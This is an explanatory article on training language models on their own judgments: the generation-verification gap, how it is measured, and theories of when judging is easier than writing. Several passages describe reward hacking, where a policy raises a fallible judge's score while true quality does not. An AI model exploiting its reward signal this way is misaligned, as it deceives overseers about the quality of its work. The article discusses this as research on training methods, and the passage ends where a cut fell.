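# The generation-verification gap: training language models on their own judgments when there are no correct answers to check against

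## What does it mean for a model to learn from its own judgments?

A large language model is a program that continues text. After its initial training, developers usually improve it using a signal about which of its outputs were good. In self-judged training, that signal comes from the model itself or an earlier copy of it. This approach is of interest mainly for work that has no answer key, such as fiction, advice or summaries. It relies on the assumption that a model can pick the better of two texts more reliably than it can write the better one on its first attempt. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap.

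*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction in this way. Qwen3-4B is a small model from Alibaba with about four billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. For each prompt, the model writes eight stories. A second copy of the model, frozen before training began, compares all 28 pairs of stories and picks the better story in each. A story's reward is the fraction of its seven comparisons that it wins, so a story with six wins gets 6/7, about 0.86, and a story with one win gets 1/7, about 0.14. A training algorithm then adjusts the writing copy's weights to make the first story more probable and the second less probable, and the process repeats with new prompts.

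Three professional annotators later compared stories from the trained model with stories from the original, and preferred the trained model's 70.5% of the time. No person or stronger model judged the stories during training, but people did supply the written criteria, or rubric, that the frozen copy applied in its comparisons.

### The loop

In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe most earlier self-improvement methods as variations on one procedure. The model, called the policy, generates several outputs, verifies them itself, and is then trained towards the ones it rated highly. The procedure can be repeated.

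| Step | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | A prompt and the current policy | Several different outputs |
| Judging | The prompt, the outputs and an instruction to judge them | A reward for each output, or a winner for each pair |
| Updating | The outputs, their rewards and the current weights | New weights |
| Repeating | The new weights and fresh prompts | Another round, with outputs that have shifted |

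Sampling yields different stories because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities and repeats this until the text ends. The probability of the whole story is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model is therefore a distribution over outputs, meaning that for each prompt it gives every possible text a probability. Training moves probability from some texts to others. If the program always took the most probable token, all eight stories would be identical and, as Song and colleagues point out, no improvement would be possible.

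Judging uses the same kind of network with a different prompt, which contains the original request, one or more outputs and a question about them. A short program then turns the model's reply into a number. Song and colleagues sometimes used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", sometimes a score from 1 to 10 that followed a written justification, and sometimes the result of a knockout tournament between outputs. All of these methods measure the judge's opinion of an output, not its true quality, which is what the developer wants to raise.

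### From verdicts to new weights

The simplest update discards what the judge disliked and trains on the rest. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on chosen texts, so that each token in them becomes more probable given the tokens before it. When the chosen texts are the model's own best outputs, the usual name is rejection sampling. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this stage of training, notes that successful uses have drawn 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt. (Best-of-N is the same selection without the training: draw N outputs, keep the one the judge prefers, and leave the weights alone.)

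The developer can keep the best output for each prompt or the best outputs across all prompts. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four outputs for each. The top five outputs overall include two from one prompt and none from the prompt whose best output the judge scored lowest, so the model isn't trained on that prompt.

Fine-tuning only on the preferred outputs makes no use of the rejected ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains on both. It keeps a fixed reference copy of the model, usually from just before DPO training. For each output, it computes the logarithm of the ratio between the current model's probability and the reference model's. It then trains the model to increase this value for the preferred output relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently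 ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on training. The original experiments used human preferences, but the calculation is the same when a model judge chooses the preferred output.

Because DPO's loss depends only on the preferred output's probability relative to the rejected one's, the probability of both often falls during training, with the rejected one falling further. Lambert reports that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to outputs that appear nowhere in the training data.

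The story-writing case used a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, receives a number for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. A raw score is hard to use alone, since 0.6 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. An older algorithm, PPO, handled this with an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, that learned to predict the reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, replaced that network with a simple average. Its method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of outputs for one prompt (64 in that paper), scores each, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation:

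advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable. In the story example, the average win rate is always 0.5 because every comparison has one winner and one loser. Before dividing by the spread, the story with six wins therefore has an advantage of about +0.36, and the story with one win has an advantage of about −0.36. Motwani and colleagues used a variant without this division. Dividing by the spread inflates small differences when the scores in a group are close together, and those differences may mean very little if the judge is noisy. Another limitation is that every token in an output receives the same advantage, so a good last paragraph in a losing story becomes less probable along with the rest.

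### The penalty for moving away

Many training recipes add a charge for changing the model too much. The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. To estimate it, one draws outputs from the new model, takes for each the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, and averages. The result is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as the new model favors texts that the old one considered unlikely. Training then maximizes

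average reward − β × KL

where the developer sets β. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the charge. It keeps the policy near the outputs on which the source of reward is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

They also restate the known optimal solution to this objective, in which each output's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to one. A smaller β gives the judge's rewards more weight. If two outputs start out equally probable and have fixed rewards of 6/7 and 1/7, the higher-reward output ends up about twice as probable as the other when β is 1, and more than 1,200 times as probable when β is 0.1. DPO aims at the same solution and uses the same β.

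It is less clear that the KL penalty helps than its popularity suggests. Lambert notes that many developers dropped it when they trained models on mathematics and code, where runs are long and the reward is harder to exploit. The case for keeping it looks stronger when the judge is fallible. Yet when Motwani and colleagues added a KL penalty to their method, the trained model's win rate against the original on one fiction benchmark fell from 73.9% to 50.5%, which is about even. This is a single comparison on a small model, and the method already had another safeguard, criteria that changed during training, but it does show that a penalty meant to limit drift can also limit improvement.

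### Checkers and judges

These updates do not depend on where the reward comes from. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a checker, a fixed procedure that decides whether an answer is correct without relying on a model's judgment. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A few lines of code extract the final answer and compare it with 77, and a match earns a reward of 1. For a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, the checker runs the code and tests whether the tenth number is 55. Many different programs can pass, so the checker does not need a reference solution, only a test that separates good solutions from bad ones.

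Lambert contrasts this with two poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better, a question no test can settle. Open-ended tasks like this, with many acceptable outputs and no answer key, are a large part of what people want from language models. Motwani and colleagues put the share at 56.4% of real use, citing a 2025 study of ChatGPT by Chatterji and colleagues. Somebody or something has to judge the outputs, and there are four candidates.

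People are the obvious judges, since their satisfaction is usually the goal, but they are slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while a label from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. At those rates, the 28 comparisons for a single prompt in the story example would cost at least $28 with people and under 28 cents with a model. That cost recurs for every prompt at every training step, because the policy keeps producing new stories. People also disagree with each other. The three annotators in the fiction study were unanimous on 70.8% of comparisons, where guessing would have given 25%, so they clearly shared some standard, but not a complete one.

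A trained reward model lets developers get more use out of human labels. They collect a set of human comparisons once and train a network on it to give each output a score. A larger difference between two scores means a higher predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring output. The network can then score millions of outputs at little cost. Collecting the comparisons is still expensive, and Song and colleagues add that human labels may offer little guidance where models already outperform people. *DeepSeekMath* also warns that an old reward model may no longer be adequate once the policy has changed, and describes a version of its method that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs, mixed with 10% of older data.

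A stronger language model can judge a model's answers without human labels. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but a lot of bias. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a consistent bias, such as one toward longer answers, pushes every update in the same direction. The more basic limit is that the developer of the most capable model has no stronger one to use as a judge.

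The remaining option is for the model to judge its own outputs. It is always available, needs no outside data, and is exactly as capable as the model that wrote them. Comparing every pair still takes computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the group size, from 28 for eight outputs to 2,016 for 64. Motwani and colleagues suggest that tournaments could recover much of the ranking with far fewer comparisons. Lambert also cites findings that language models prefer their own responses to those of other models, but this bias matters little when the same model wrote every candidate. A more serious worry is that the model has the same blind spots when it judges as when it writes. If it cannot tell a stale metaphor from a fresh one, it will write stale metaphors and approve of them, and nothing in the training loop will correct it.

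The value of self-judged training depends on whether judging is easier than producing for the given model and task, and whether the judgments stay informative once the model has been trained on them. Song and colleagues treat the claim that judging is easier as an intuition supporting a hypothesis, so they measured it. If the judge picks winners no better than chance, training shifts probability among texts without making them better on average. Each round also makes the outputs that the judge scores highly more common, including any it scores highly for bad reasons, so the reward can rise while true quality does not. This failure is called reward hacking. A checker that looks for 77 is as accurate at step 1,000 as at step 1, but a frozen judge may become less reliable because the stories it scores at step 1,000 come from a model trained on its earlier scores.

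## How is the gap between judging and producing measured?

If a model's judgments carry information about quality, the outputs it prefers should be better on average than its outputs overall. Song and colleagues measure this improvement without a training run. They score a model's outputs, have the model filter them by its own judgment, score those that remain, and take the difference.

### Absolute and relative gaps

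The definition starts from a utility, a number for how good an output really is. In mathematics the utility is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so a model's average utility is simply its accuracy. A judge gives each output a score, and a fixed rule converts the score into a weight. Multiplying each output's probability by its weight, and rescaling so that the probabilities for each prompt again sum to one, produces a reweighted distribution. The generation-verification gap compares the two distributions:

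gap = average utility after reweighting − average utility before

If the rule gives a weight of 1 to scores above a threshold and 0 to the rest, the reweighting is rejection sampling. If the weight is exp(score/β), the reweighting gives the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The definition covers both rules but leaves out the training step, which can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to judgment. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned models on their own selected answers, two improved by more than the gap because they had also learned the answer format the test required.

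For a single prompt, a line of algebra turns the definition into

gap = covariance of weight and utility / average weight

The covariance is positive when better outputs tend to receive higher weights, even if the judge makes many mistakes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to one question and 600 are correct. The judge accepts 552 of the correct answers (92%) and 248 of the wrong ones (62%). Of the 800 accepted answers, 69% are correct, up from 60% of the original 1,000, so the gap is 9 percentage points even though the judge accepts most of the wrong answers.

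The same 9 points would be impossible for a model that is already 99% correct. The relative gap therefore divides by the room left for improvement:

relative gap = (utility after − utility before) / (highest possible utility − utility before)

Going from 60% to 69% is an absolute gap of 9 points and a relative gap of 22.5%, because it closes 9 of the 40 points missing from 100%. Going from 99% to 99.5% is an absolute gap of 0.5 points but a relative gap of 50%.

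The relative gap is defined as the average of these ratios over prompts, so it is sensitive to prompts that the model nearly always gets right. If filtering lowers accuracy on such a prompt from 99% to 98%, the relative gap for that prompt is −100%. This average also differs from the average gap divided by the average error rate, and the published results seem to mix the two. For example, Qwen-1.5 72B is 74.55% accurate on a test of school mathematics, so its error rate is 25.45%. One judging method gives it a gap of 4.84 points and a relative gap of 19.01%, which is 4.84 divided by 25.45. Another method gives it a gap of 3.55 points and a relative gap of 21.82%, but 3.55 divided by 25.45 is only 13.9%. Relative gaps are therefore safer for comparing models under one judging method than for comparing judging methods.

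### The same name for the opposite quantity

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, use the term differently, to mean how often a model produces a correct answer that the judge fails to pick. They measure this by taking Pass@K, the share of questions for which at least one of K sampled answers is correct, and subtracting the share for which the selected answer is correct.

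The results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, are enough to calculate both quantities. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question.

| How the answer is chosen | Correct | Gain over the first answer | Shortfall from Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no selection | 42.9% | 0 | 38.1 points |
| Self-verification | 43.1% | 0.2 points | 37.9 points |
| Weaver | 72.1% | 29.2 points | 8.9 points |
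| Perfect selection | 81.0% | 38.1 points | 0 |

The gain and the shortfall always add up to 38.1 points, so a better judge increases the gain, which is the gap as Song and colleagues define it, and reduces the shortfall, which is the gap in the other sense. From here on, "generation-verification gap" means the gain. The shortfall is useful for measuring correct answers that go unused, but calculating it requires knowing whether any of the 100 answers was correct. On a multiple-choice test, some correct answers may be lucky guesses, and a story has no correct answer to check against.

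Weaver, the system in the third row, combines the scores of 33 judges and reward models, most of them different from the model that wrote the answers, so it does not rely on self-judgment. Some judges are much better than others, and a plain average of ten highly ranked reward models scored 41.3%, less than using the first answer. Weaver estimates each judge's accuracy from its pattern of agreement with the others and gives accurate judges more weight. The estimate assumes that the judges' errors are independent, given whether the answer is correct. Weaver also uses correct answers for 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate how often the generated answers are right.

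### Results for the models of 2024

Song and colleagues measured the gap in seven model families: three generations each of Qwen and Llama, plus Yi-1.5. They used base models, which have had only their initial training, because later training may already include a round of self-improvement. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. The main tests were GSM8K (about 1,300 school-level word problems) and MATH (5,000 harder problems).

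They turned each judging method into a filter. For the "Correct" method, they divided the probability of "Correct" by the combined probability of "Correct" and "Incorrect", and for the results below they kept the top 20% of answers to each question. For the reasoned score, they kept answers that scored at least 8 out of 10. The knockout tournament ran for five rounds, which left one answer in 32. The table gives some of the absolute gaps on GSM8K, in percentage points.

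| Base model | Accuracy | Probability of "Correct" | Reasoned score | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5 0.5B | 11.3% | −1.4 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen-1.5 7B | 53.2% | 7.4 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen-1.5 14B | 63.9% | −5.6 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-1.5 72B | 74.6% | 4.8 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
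| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 4.9 | 3.4 | 5.7 |

Most of these gaps are small, and even these are somewhat inflated, because Song and colleagues reported results at the thresholds that worked best, which can't be identified without an answer key. The best thresholds were similar across models, so a developer could tune them on a small model and reuse them on a large one. Song and colleagues do not expect them to carry over from one task to another.

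Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves, and report that Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B have no positive gap under nearly all methods. Their figures clearly support this only for Qwen-1.5 0.5B. The other two models have gaps of 2 to 3 points when the judgment is the probability the model assigns to "Correct", but at most about 1 point when the model must write out a justification. This fits Song and colleagues' explanation that small models lack the reasoning and instruction-following that such judging needs.

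The choice of method can change whether the measured gap is positive or negative. Qwen-1.5 14B loses 5.6 points when it filters by the probability of "Correct" and gains 1.7 when it filters by reasoned score. A measured gap therefore depends on the combination of writer, judge, filter and the question put to the judge. A negative result may only mean that the question was poorly chosen.

Song and colleagues' best-known finding is that the relative gap, measured with the reasoned score, rises with pre-training compute, the amount of arithmetic spent on a model's initial training. From the smallest model to the largest, the gap is 1.6%, 10.0%, 13.7% and 14.3% in the Qwen-2 family, and 0.4%, 1.8% and 12.2% in Llama-2. They conjecture that the gap grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount, and that this amount differs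 between families. In Qwen-1.5, the gap falls from 6.9% to 5.5% between the 4B and 7B models before reaching 15.0% at 72B, so the trend is less regular than their word "monotonic" suggests. With the tournament method, the gap does not rise steadily.

The absolute gap shows no clear trend with compute. Measured by reasoned score, it is 2.1 points for Qwen-1.5 4B and 2.5 points for the 72B model, which is 18 times as large. The main thing that grows is the share of errors that self-judgment removes, largely because larger models make fewer errors. This is still an achievement, since a strong model's errors are probably harder to spot, but larger models do not necessarily gain more accuracy from judging themselves.

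Asking a judge in several ways and keeping only the answers that pass every time can give a larger gap than any single method. This can work because the methods' verdicts correlate only weakly, so they make different mistakes. For Qwen-2 7B, the probability of "Correct" alone gives a gap of 4.7 points, a reasoned yes-or-no verdict 2.4 and the reasoned score 2.0, while requiring all three gives 5.5. For Qwen-2 72B, the best single method gives 2.5 points and all three give 3.7. The gain depends on every filter being useful. Qwen-1.5 14B gains 2.5 points from its two reasoned methods together, but adding the harmful "Correct" filter turns that into a loss of 5.6. Even methods that each help separately can do worse together than the best one alone, as they do for Llama-3.1 8B (3.0 points against 4.3).

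### When one model judges another

As a self-judging model grows, its judgments improve but its mistakes also become harder to catch. Song and colleagues separated these effects by having one model write and another judge, within the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. The gap grew when a larger model judged the same writer, and shrank when the same judge was given a larger writer. When a small model judged a large one, the gap was not always positive.

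Later work has confirmed that how well a judge catches wrong answers depends on which model wrote them. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 14 open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o as both writers and judges. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak writers often contradict themselves or make other obvious errors, while strong writers tend to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong answers look sound.

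A larger judge has an advantage only under some conditions. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o improved accuracy hardly more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when the model writing the solutions was strong, or when the problems were very easy or very hard. In those cases, neither judge raised accuracy by more than about 10 points. On hard problems, this is partly because a judge often works out its own answer for comparison, gets it wrong, and rejects a correct solution.

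Judges also help less when they resemble the writer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks with known answers. Judges from a different family produced larger gains than judges from the same family, and models judging themselves gained least. To find out why, they converted the models' solutions into numerical vectors and compared them. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers, which supports the worry about shared blind spots.

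### Do newer models still have a gap?

The scaling result came from base models, but people mostly use models that have had further training. When Song and colleagues repeated part of their work on chat versions, the trend held for the three Llama-2 models but disappeared for Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) likewise found no simple relation between parameter count and the reliability of self-verification. Reliability improved from a 1.5B to a 7B Qwen model, but an 8B model from another family did not match the 7B model.

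Lu and colleagues give the strongest reason to doubt that the gap keeps growing. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the writer's overall accuracy. It is close to the absolute gap, but a judge can also raise it by accepting more answers to easy questions. This does not raise the score under Song and colleagues' reweighting, which is done separately for each prompt. Verifier gain was a good predictor of the actual improvement when models resampled up to ten times until a judge accepted an answer. When models judged their own answers, the gain was minimal in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, two families trained to reason at length before answering, and larger in the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. Training for reasoning made the Qwen models much better at solving problems, but also more likely to approve their own wrong answers.

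Their explanation is that reasoning models already check their work while writing. A search for phrases such as "let me check" found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older families. Such phrases are only a rough sign of real checking, and the comparison does not prove that checking caused the smaller gain. If the explanation is right, a single answer from such a model has already been partly checked, so a separate round of judging improves it less. The same models were especially good at judging other families' answers, so a small gap does not imply that a model is a poor judge.

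Saad-Falcon and colleagues obtained a similar result without a reasoning model. Self-verification over 100 answers changed the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B by between −0.6 and +0.2 points on four benchmarks. Song and colleagues saw almost no gap on trivia questions, but the later paper *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports a gap that appears only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training.

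### Measuring the gap for stories

All of these measurements use an answer key to calculate utility. Motwani and colleagues adapted the definition to open-ended work by putting a quality function, a number from 0 to 1 for each output, in place of correctness:

best-of-N gap = average quality of the output the model picks from N draws − average quality of a single draw

The model has a gap if this difference is positive for some N. Picking a winner also reweights the outputs, with each output's weight depending on its chance of being picked. This method needs no threshold, but the size of the gap depends on N, so a best-of-2 gap can't be compared with a best-of-16 gap.

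In the fiction test, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each wrote N stories per prompt, compared every pair, and picked the story with the most wins. GPT-5.2, a stronger model from OpenAI, then compared the pick with five other stories written for the same prompt. If self-selection were useless, the pick would win about half the time. It won more than half the time from N = 2 onwards, and its win rate rose with N. The 8B model did better than the 4B model at every N. By contrast, the Qwen3 family gained little from self-judgment in Lu and colleagues' tests. Stories may leave more room for selection than questions with answers do, or this measurement may overstate the benefit.

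Motwani and colleagues explicitly treat GPT-5.2's verdicts as the ground truth for quality. If its rating of a story is the true quality plus an error, the covariance formula splits the measured gap into the real gap and a part that comes from any tendency of Qwen3 to pick stories that GPT-5.2 overrates. If both models overrate ornate imagery, Qwen3 will pick ornate stories, GPT-5.2 will rate them highly, and the measured gap will be positive even if readers see no improvement. Errors unrelated to Qwen3's choices do less harm, since they add nothing to an average difference in ratings and only pull a win rate towards 50%. The experiment therefore establishes that the two models agree more than they would by chance, but leaves open how much of that agreement is about quality.

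A win rate also ignores how much better or worse each story is, so it may not reflect the average difference in quality, which the definition uses. In Motwani and colleagues' later tests, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus chose the trained model's stories over the original model's in 59.2% of comparisons, but gave them a slightly lower average score, 40.0 against 40.8 out of 100. The win rate also depends on the outside judge. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, it was 69.3% on the same benchmark.

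The best evidence that the agreement partly reflects quality is indirect. Human annotators preferred the stories of the model trained with Qwen3-4B's own comparisons, and a preference shared only by language models could not easily produce that result. But the annotators compared a trained model with an untrained one, and the training also used a written rubric, so their preferences do not measure the size of the original gap. A direct test would ask readers to compare the story that the untrained model picked with a randomly drawn story for the same prompt. Even that test would be imprecise, because expert readers of fiction agree only moderately. Motwani and colleagues cite a figure of about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

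## For which tasks is judging easier than producing?

Self-judgment improved answers to school mathematics problems, made almost no difference on trivia, and appears to pick out better short stories. Three general arguments, from the theory of computation, learning theory and psychology, predict that judging should be easier than producing. Each gives a reason to expect a gap on some tasks, but none shows that a particular model judges prose better than it writes it.

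### Checking a solution and finding one

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. Sudoku, extended to grids of any size, would be one of them.

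Motwani and colleagues point out that anyone with a checker can also produce solutions by proposing candidates and testing each one. The difference between the two jobs is the work this search takes. A 4-by-4 Sudoku with ten blank cells has about a million possible fillings, but checking one means looking at only four rows, four columns and four boxes.

The argument requires an exact test, and nobody has one for whether a story is good. Selecting outputs with a fallible judge can raise their average quality, but it doesn't guarantee the quality of any single output. The theory also describes how the best possible method performs as problems grow, so it doesn't establish whether a particular network reliably checks anything when it reads a 1,000-word story.

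### A judge as a simpler function

The argument from learning theory starts from a puzzle about training on human preferences. Developers can train a policy directly on human comparisons, as DPO does, or train a reward model on the comparisons and then use it to train the policy. The second method usually works better, although the reward model can't contain any information about people's preferences that wasn't already in the comparisons. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that under idealized conditions the two methods lead to the same policy, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions. But when they trained models to summarize posts with both methods, using the same starting model, data and optimizer, GPT-4o still judged the summaries from the second method to be better.

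They argue that a judge is often a simpler function than a writer, so training can find it from fewer examples. To judge routes through a maze, for example, a model only has to learn that a route that reaches the goal without crossing a wall beats one that doesn't. To walk the maze, it has to learn the right direction in every cell. Once training has found a simple judge, reinforcement learning only has to consider policies that are best according to some simple judge, a much smaller set than all policies.

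Swamy and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their explanation. The standard theory counts how many functions a network could represent, and a reward model built from the same network as the policy can represent just as many. They must therefore also assume that training favors simple functions even in large networks. Many experiments support this, but researchers disagree about why it happens.

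There is some direct evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. A reward model much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries picked the best of N about as well as a reward model the same size as the writer, and a much larger one did no better. Simple judging could explain this, but the comparisons may also have contained too little information for a larger reward model to benefit from.

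All of these judges had learned from human comparisons. Although a good judge is easy to learn from labels, a model that is only prompted to judge its own work may not have learned to judge well. The study's closest result to self-judgment used a policy trained with DPO, whose probabilities also define a score for each output. Filtering the policy's summaries by its own score improved them, but a separately trained reward model was clearly better at ranking them.

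### Recognition and recall

Psychologists distinguish recalling a name from recognizing it in a list, and some theories hold that the two rely on partly different mechanisms. *The Future of Facts* draws a parallel with language models. To check a statement, a model has to choose between a few tokens, such as "True" and "False", but to write an answer it has to get a whole sequence right, and errors can compound.

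Motwani and colleagues argue that the gap between producing and judging is wider in creative work. A writer has to search beyond familiar solutions for a story that is both good and unlike existing ones, while a reader only has to react to the result.

The analogy with people is loose because a language model's initial training consists of predicting text, which trains it far more in producing than in judging. Having to assess novelty also makes judging harder. A reader who has never seen a particular twist ending will think it is original, and a model that produces that ending because it is common must then identify it as common when judging it.

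### The halting-program objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued against the general claim that checking is easier than producing in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will stop. According to Wentworth, people believe the general claim because they think of problems in NP, which are easy to check by definition. The claim therefore holds only among problems that are easy to check.

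A commenter gave a more practical example, numbers that are the product of exactly two primes. Multiplying two large primes is fast, but recognizing such a number means factoring it, which is very slow.

Other commenters replied that these comparisons are unfair, because the producer may choose the easiest case while the checker must handle all of them. A program with no loops or recursion is easy to write, and it is just as easy to see that it stops. If a program is too tangled to follow, the checker can send it back and ask for a clearer one. The producer can also supply evidence. Someone who multiplied two primes can provide them along with the product, which makes checking easy too.

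A reply defending the post instead argued that checking gets hard when an adversary is searching for cases that fool the checker. On this view, reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

In self-judged training, the judge's task is at first much easier than deciding whether arbitrary programs halt. The judge sees outputs from one model and only has to prefer the better output somewhat more often than chance. The objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that an untrained model has a gap. It becomes stronger once training begins, because training favors whatever the judge accepts, which works like an adversary's search even though nothing in the process intends to deceive. Having the judge mark down work that is hard to follow also has a drawback, because it will push the policy towards stories and plans that are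 easy to assess, whether or not they are the best ones.

### The Generative AI Paradox

*The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2023) was an early experimental challenge to the view that judging is easier than producing. It proposed that models learn to produce expert-like outputs without a matching ability to understand them, whereas people usually understand before they can produce.

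"The Generative AI Paradox" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summarization and common-sense questions. Each model wrote answers, which crowd workers judged for correctness, and also tried to pick the correct answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one of the models beat people at writing but lost to them at choosing, and on 7 sets both models did. The models had the most trouble choosing when the wrong answers contained subtle errors. On XSUM, a set of summarization tasks, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the wrong ones were off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were wrong in small ways. People were accurate in both cases. GPT-4 also failed simple questions about its own writing. It wrote a story about three friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one design.

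These results do not contradict the generation-verification gap, because West and colleagues compared models with people. Suppose a model writes an acceptable answer 80% of the time and picks the right one 90% of the time, while people who write equally well pick the right one 97% of the time. The paradox would hold, but the model's judgment might still improve its own writing. The model's two percentages are not directly comparable, though, because accuracy at choosing depends on how plausible the wrong options are. In the study's image experiments, the models that chose among images were more accurate than the model that generated them, but less accurate than people.

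Song and colleagues later measured gaps in mathematics that confirm a model can improve its answers by judging them itself. *The Future of Facts* treats the paradox as evidence about a different kind of task, and does not explain why judging is easier than producing in some settings and harder in others. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its 19% is weak evidence about current judges. The experiment is still a useful warning, because GPT-4 would have looked like a perfect judge of summaries if the wrong answers in the test had been obvious.

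### What makes a task easy to check

In the essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei orders tasks by how hard they are to check compared with doing them. Sudoku and crosswords are far easier to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli takes a second, but testing it takes years.

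Preparation can make a task easier to judge. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of tests lets a reviewer check code without reading it. A written rubric also makes stories easier to judge, though the judgments are still inexact.

Wei proposes that the more of five conditions a task meets, the easier it is to train AI on it. The table shows how these conditions apply to a checker for programs and a model that compares stories.

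| Condition | Unit tests for a program | A model comparing stories |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Mostly | Only in part |
| Checking one solution takes seconds | Usually | Yes |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | Yes |
| The verdict closely tracks quality | Yes, if the tests are thorough | Uncertain |
| Solutions can be ranked by how good they are | By the share of tests passed | By the share of comparisons won |

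A model judge is fast, scales well and can rank. It is weaker on agreement about quality and on noise, and without agreement and low noise, a high reward isn't a reliable sign of good work. Wei's evidence for the "law" is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, nearly all of which meet the first four conditions. But Wei also notes that benchmarks that fail these conditions rarely become popular, so this record is weaker evidence of how AI would do on tasks that are hard to check.

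### Trivia and Sudoku

Song and colleagues tested the intuition at two extremes. One test used 3,610 trivia questions from Natural Questions. They expected no gap there, because a model either learned a fact in training or did not, and checking its answer adds no knowledge. The other test used 288 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, each with one solution, for which the gap should in theory be large. The table gives the gaps for three Qwen-2 base models in percentage points. The trivia results are from the filter that gave the larger gaps.

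| Model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| Qwen-2 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

The trivia result matched the prediction. In Sudoku, the 72B model raised its accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% by filtering its own answers, a much larger gain than any it made in mathematics. The smaller models gained nothing, even though checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated digits and confirming that the given ones are unchanged. Across all the families tested, only the largest models, such as Qwen-1.5 72B and Llama-3.1 70B, had a substantial gap.

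Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data included examples of people checking mathematics but few of anyone checking a Sudoku, so smaller models could not infer how to do it. They describe their analysis as mostly after the fact. Whatever the cause, a task can be easy to check in theory and still be too hard for a particular model to check. The 72B model had a large gap because it could check grids fairly well but was still very bad at filling them in.

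### Facts that a model has half learned

*The Future of Facts* (May 2026) challenges the idea that factual questions have no gap. The researchers taught models 150 invented facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They used two sizes of model from each of four families and trained each model on ten differently worded statements of every fact. After every pass through the data, they tested whether each model could supply the correct answer, confirm it, and reject a false one.

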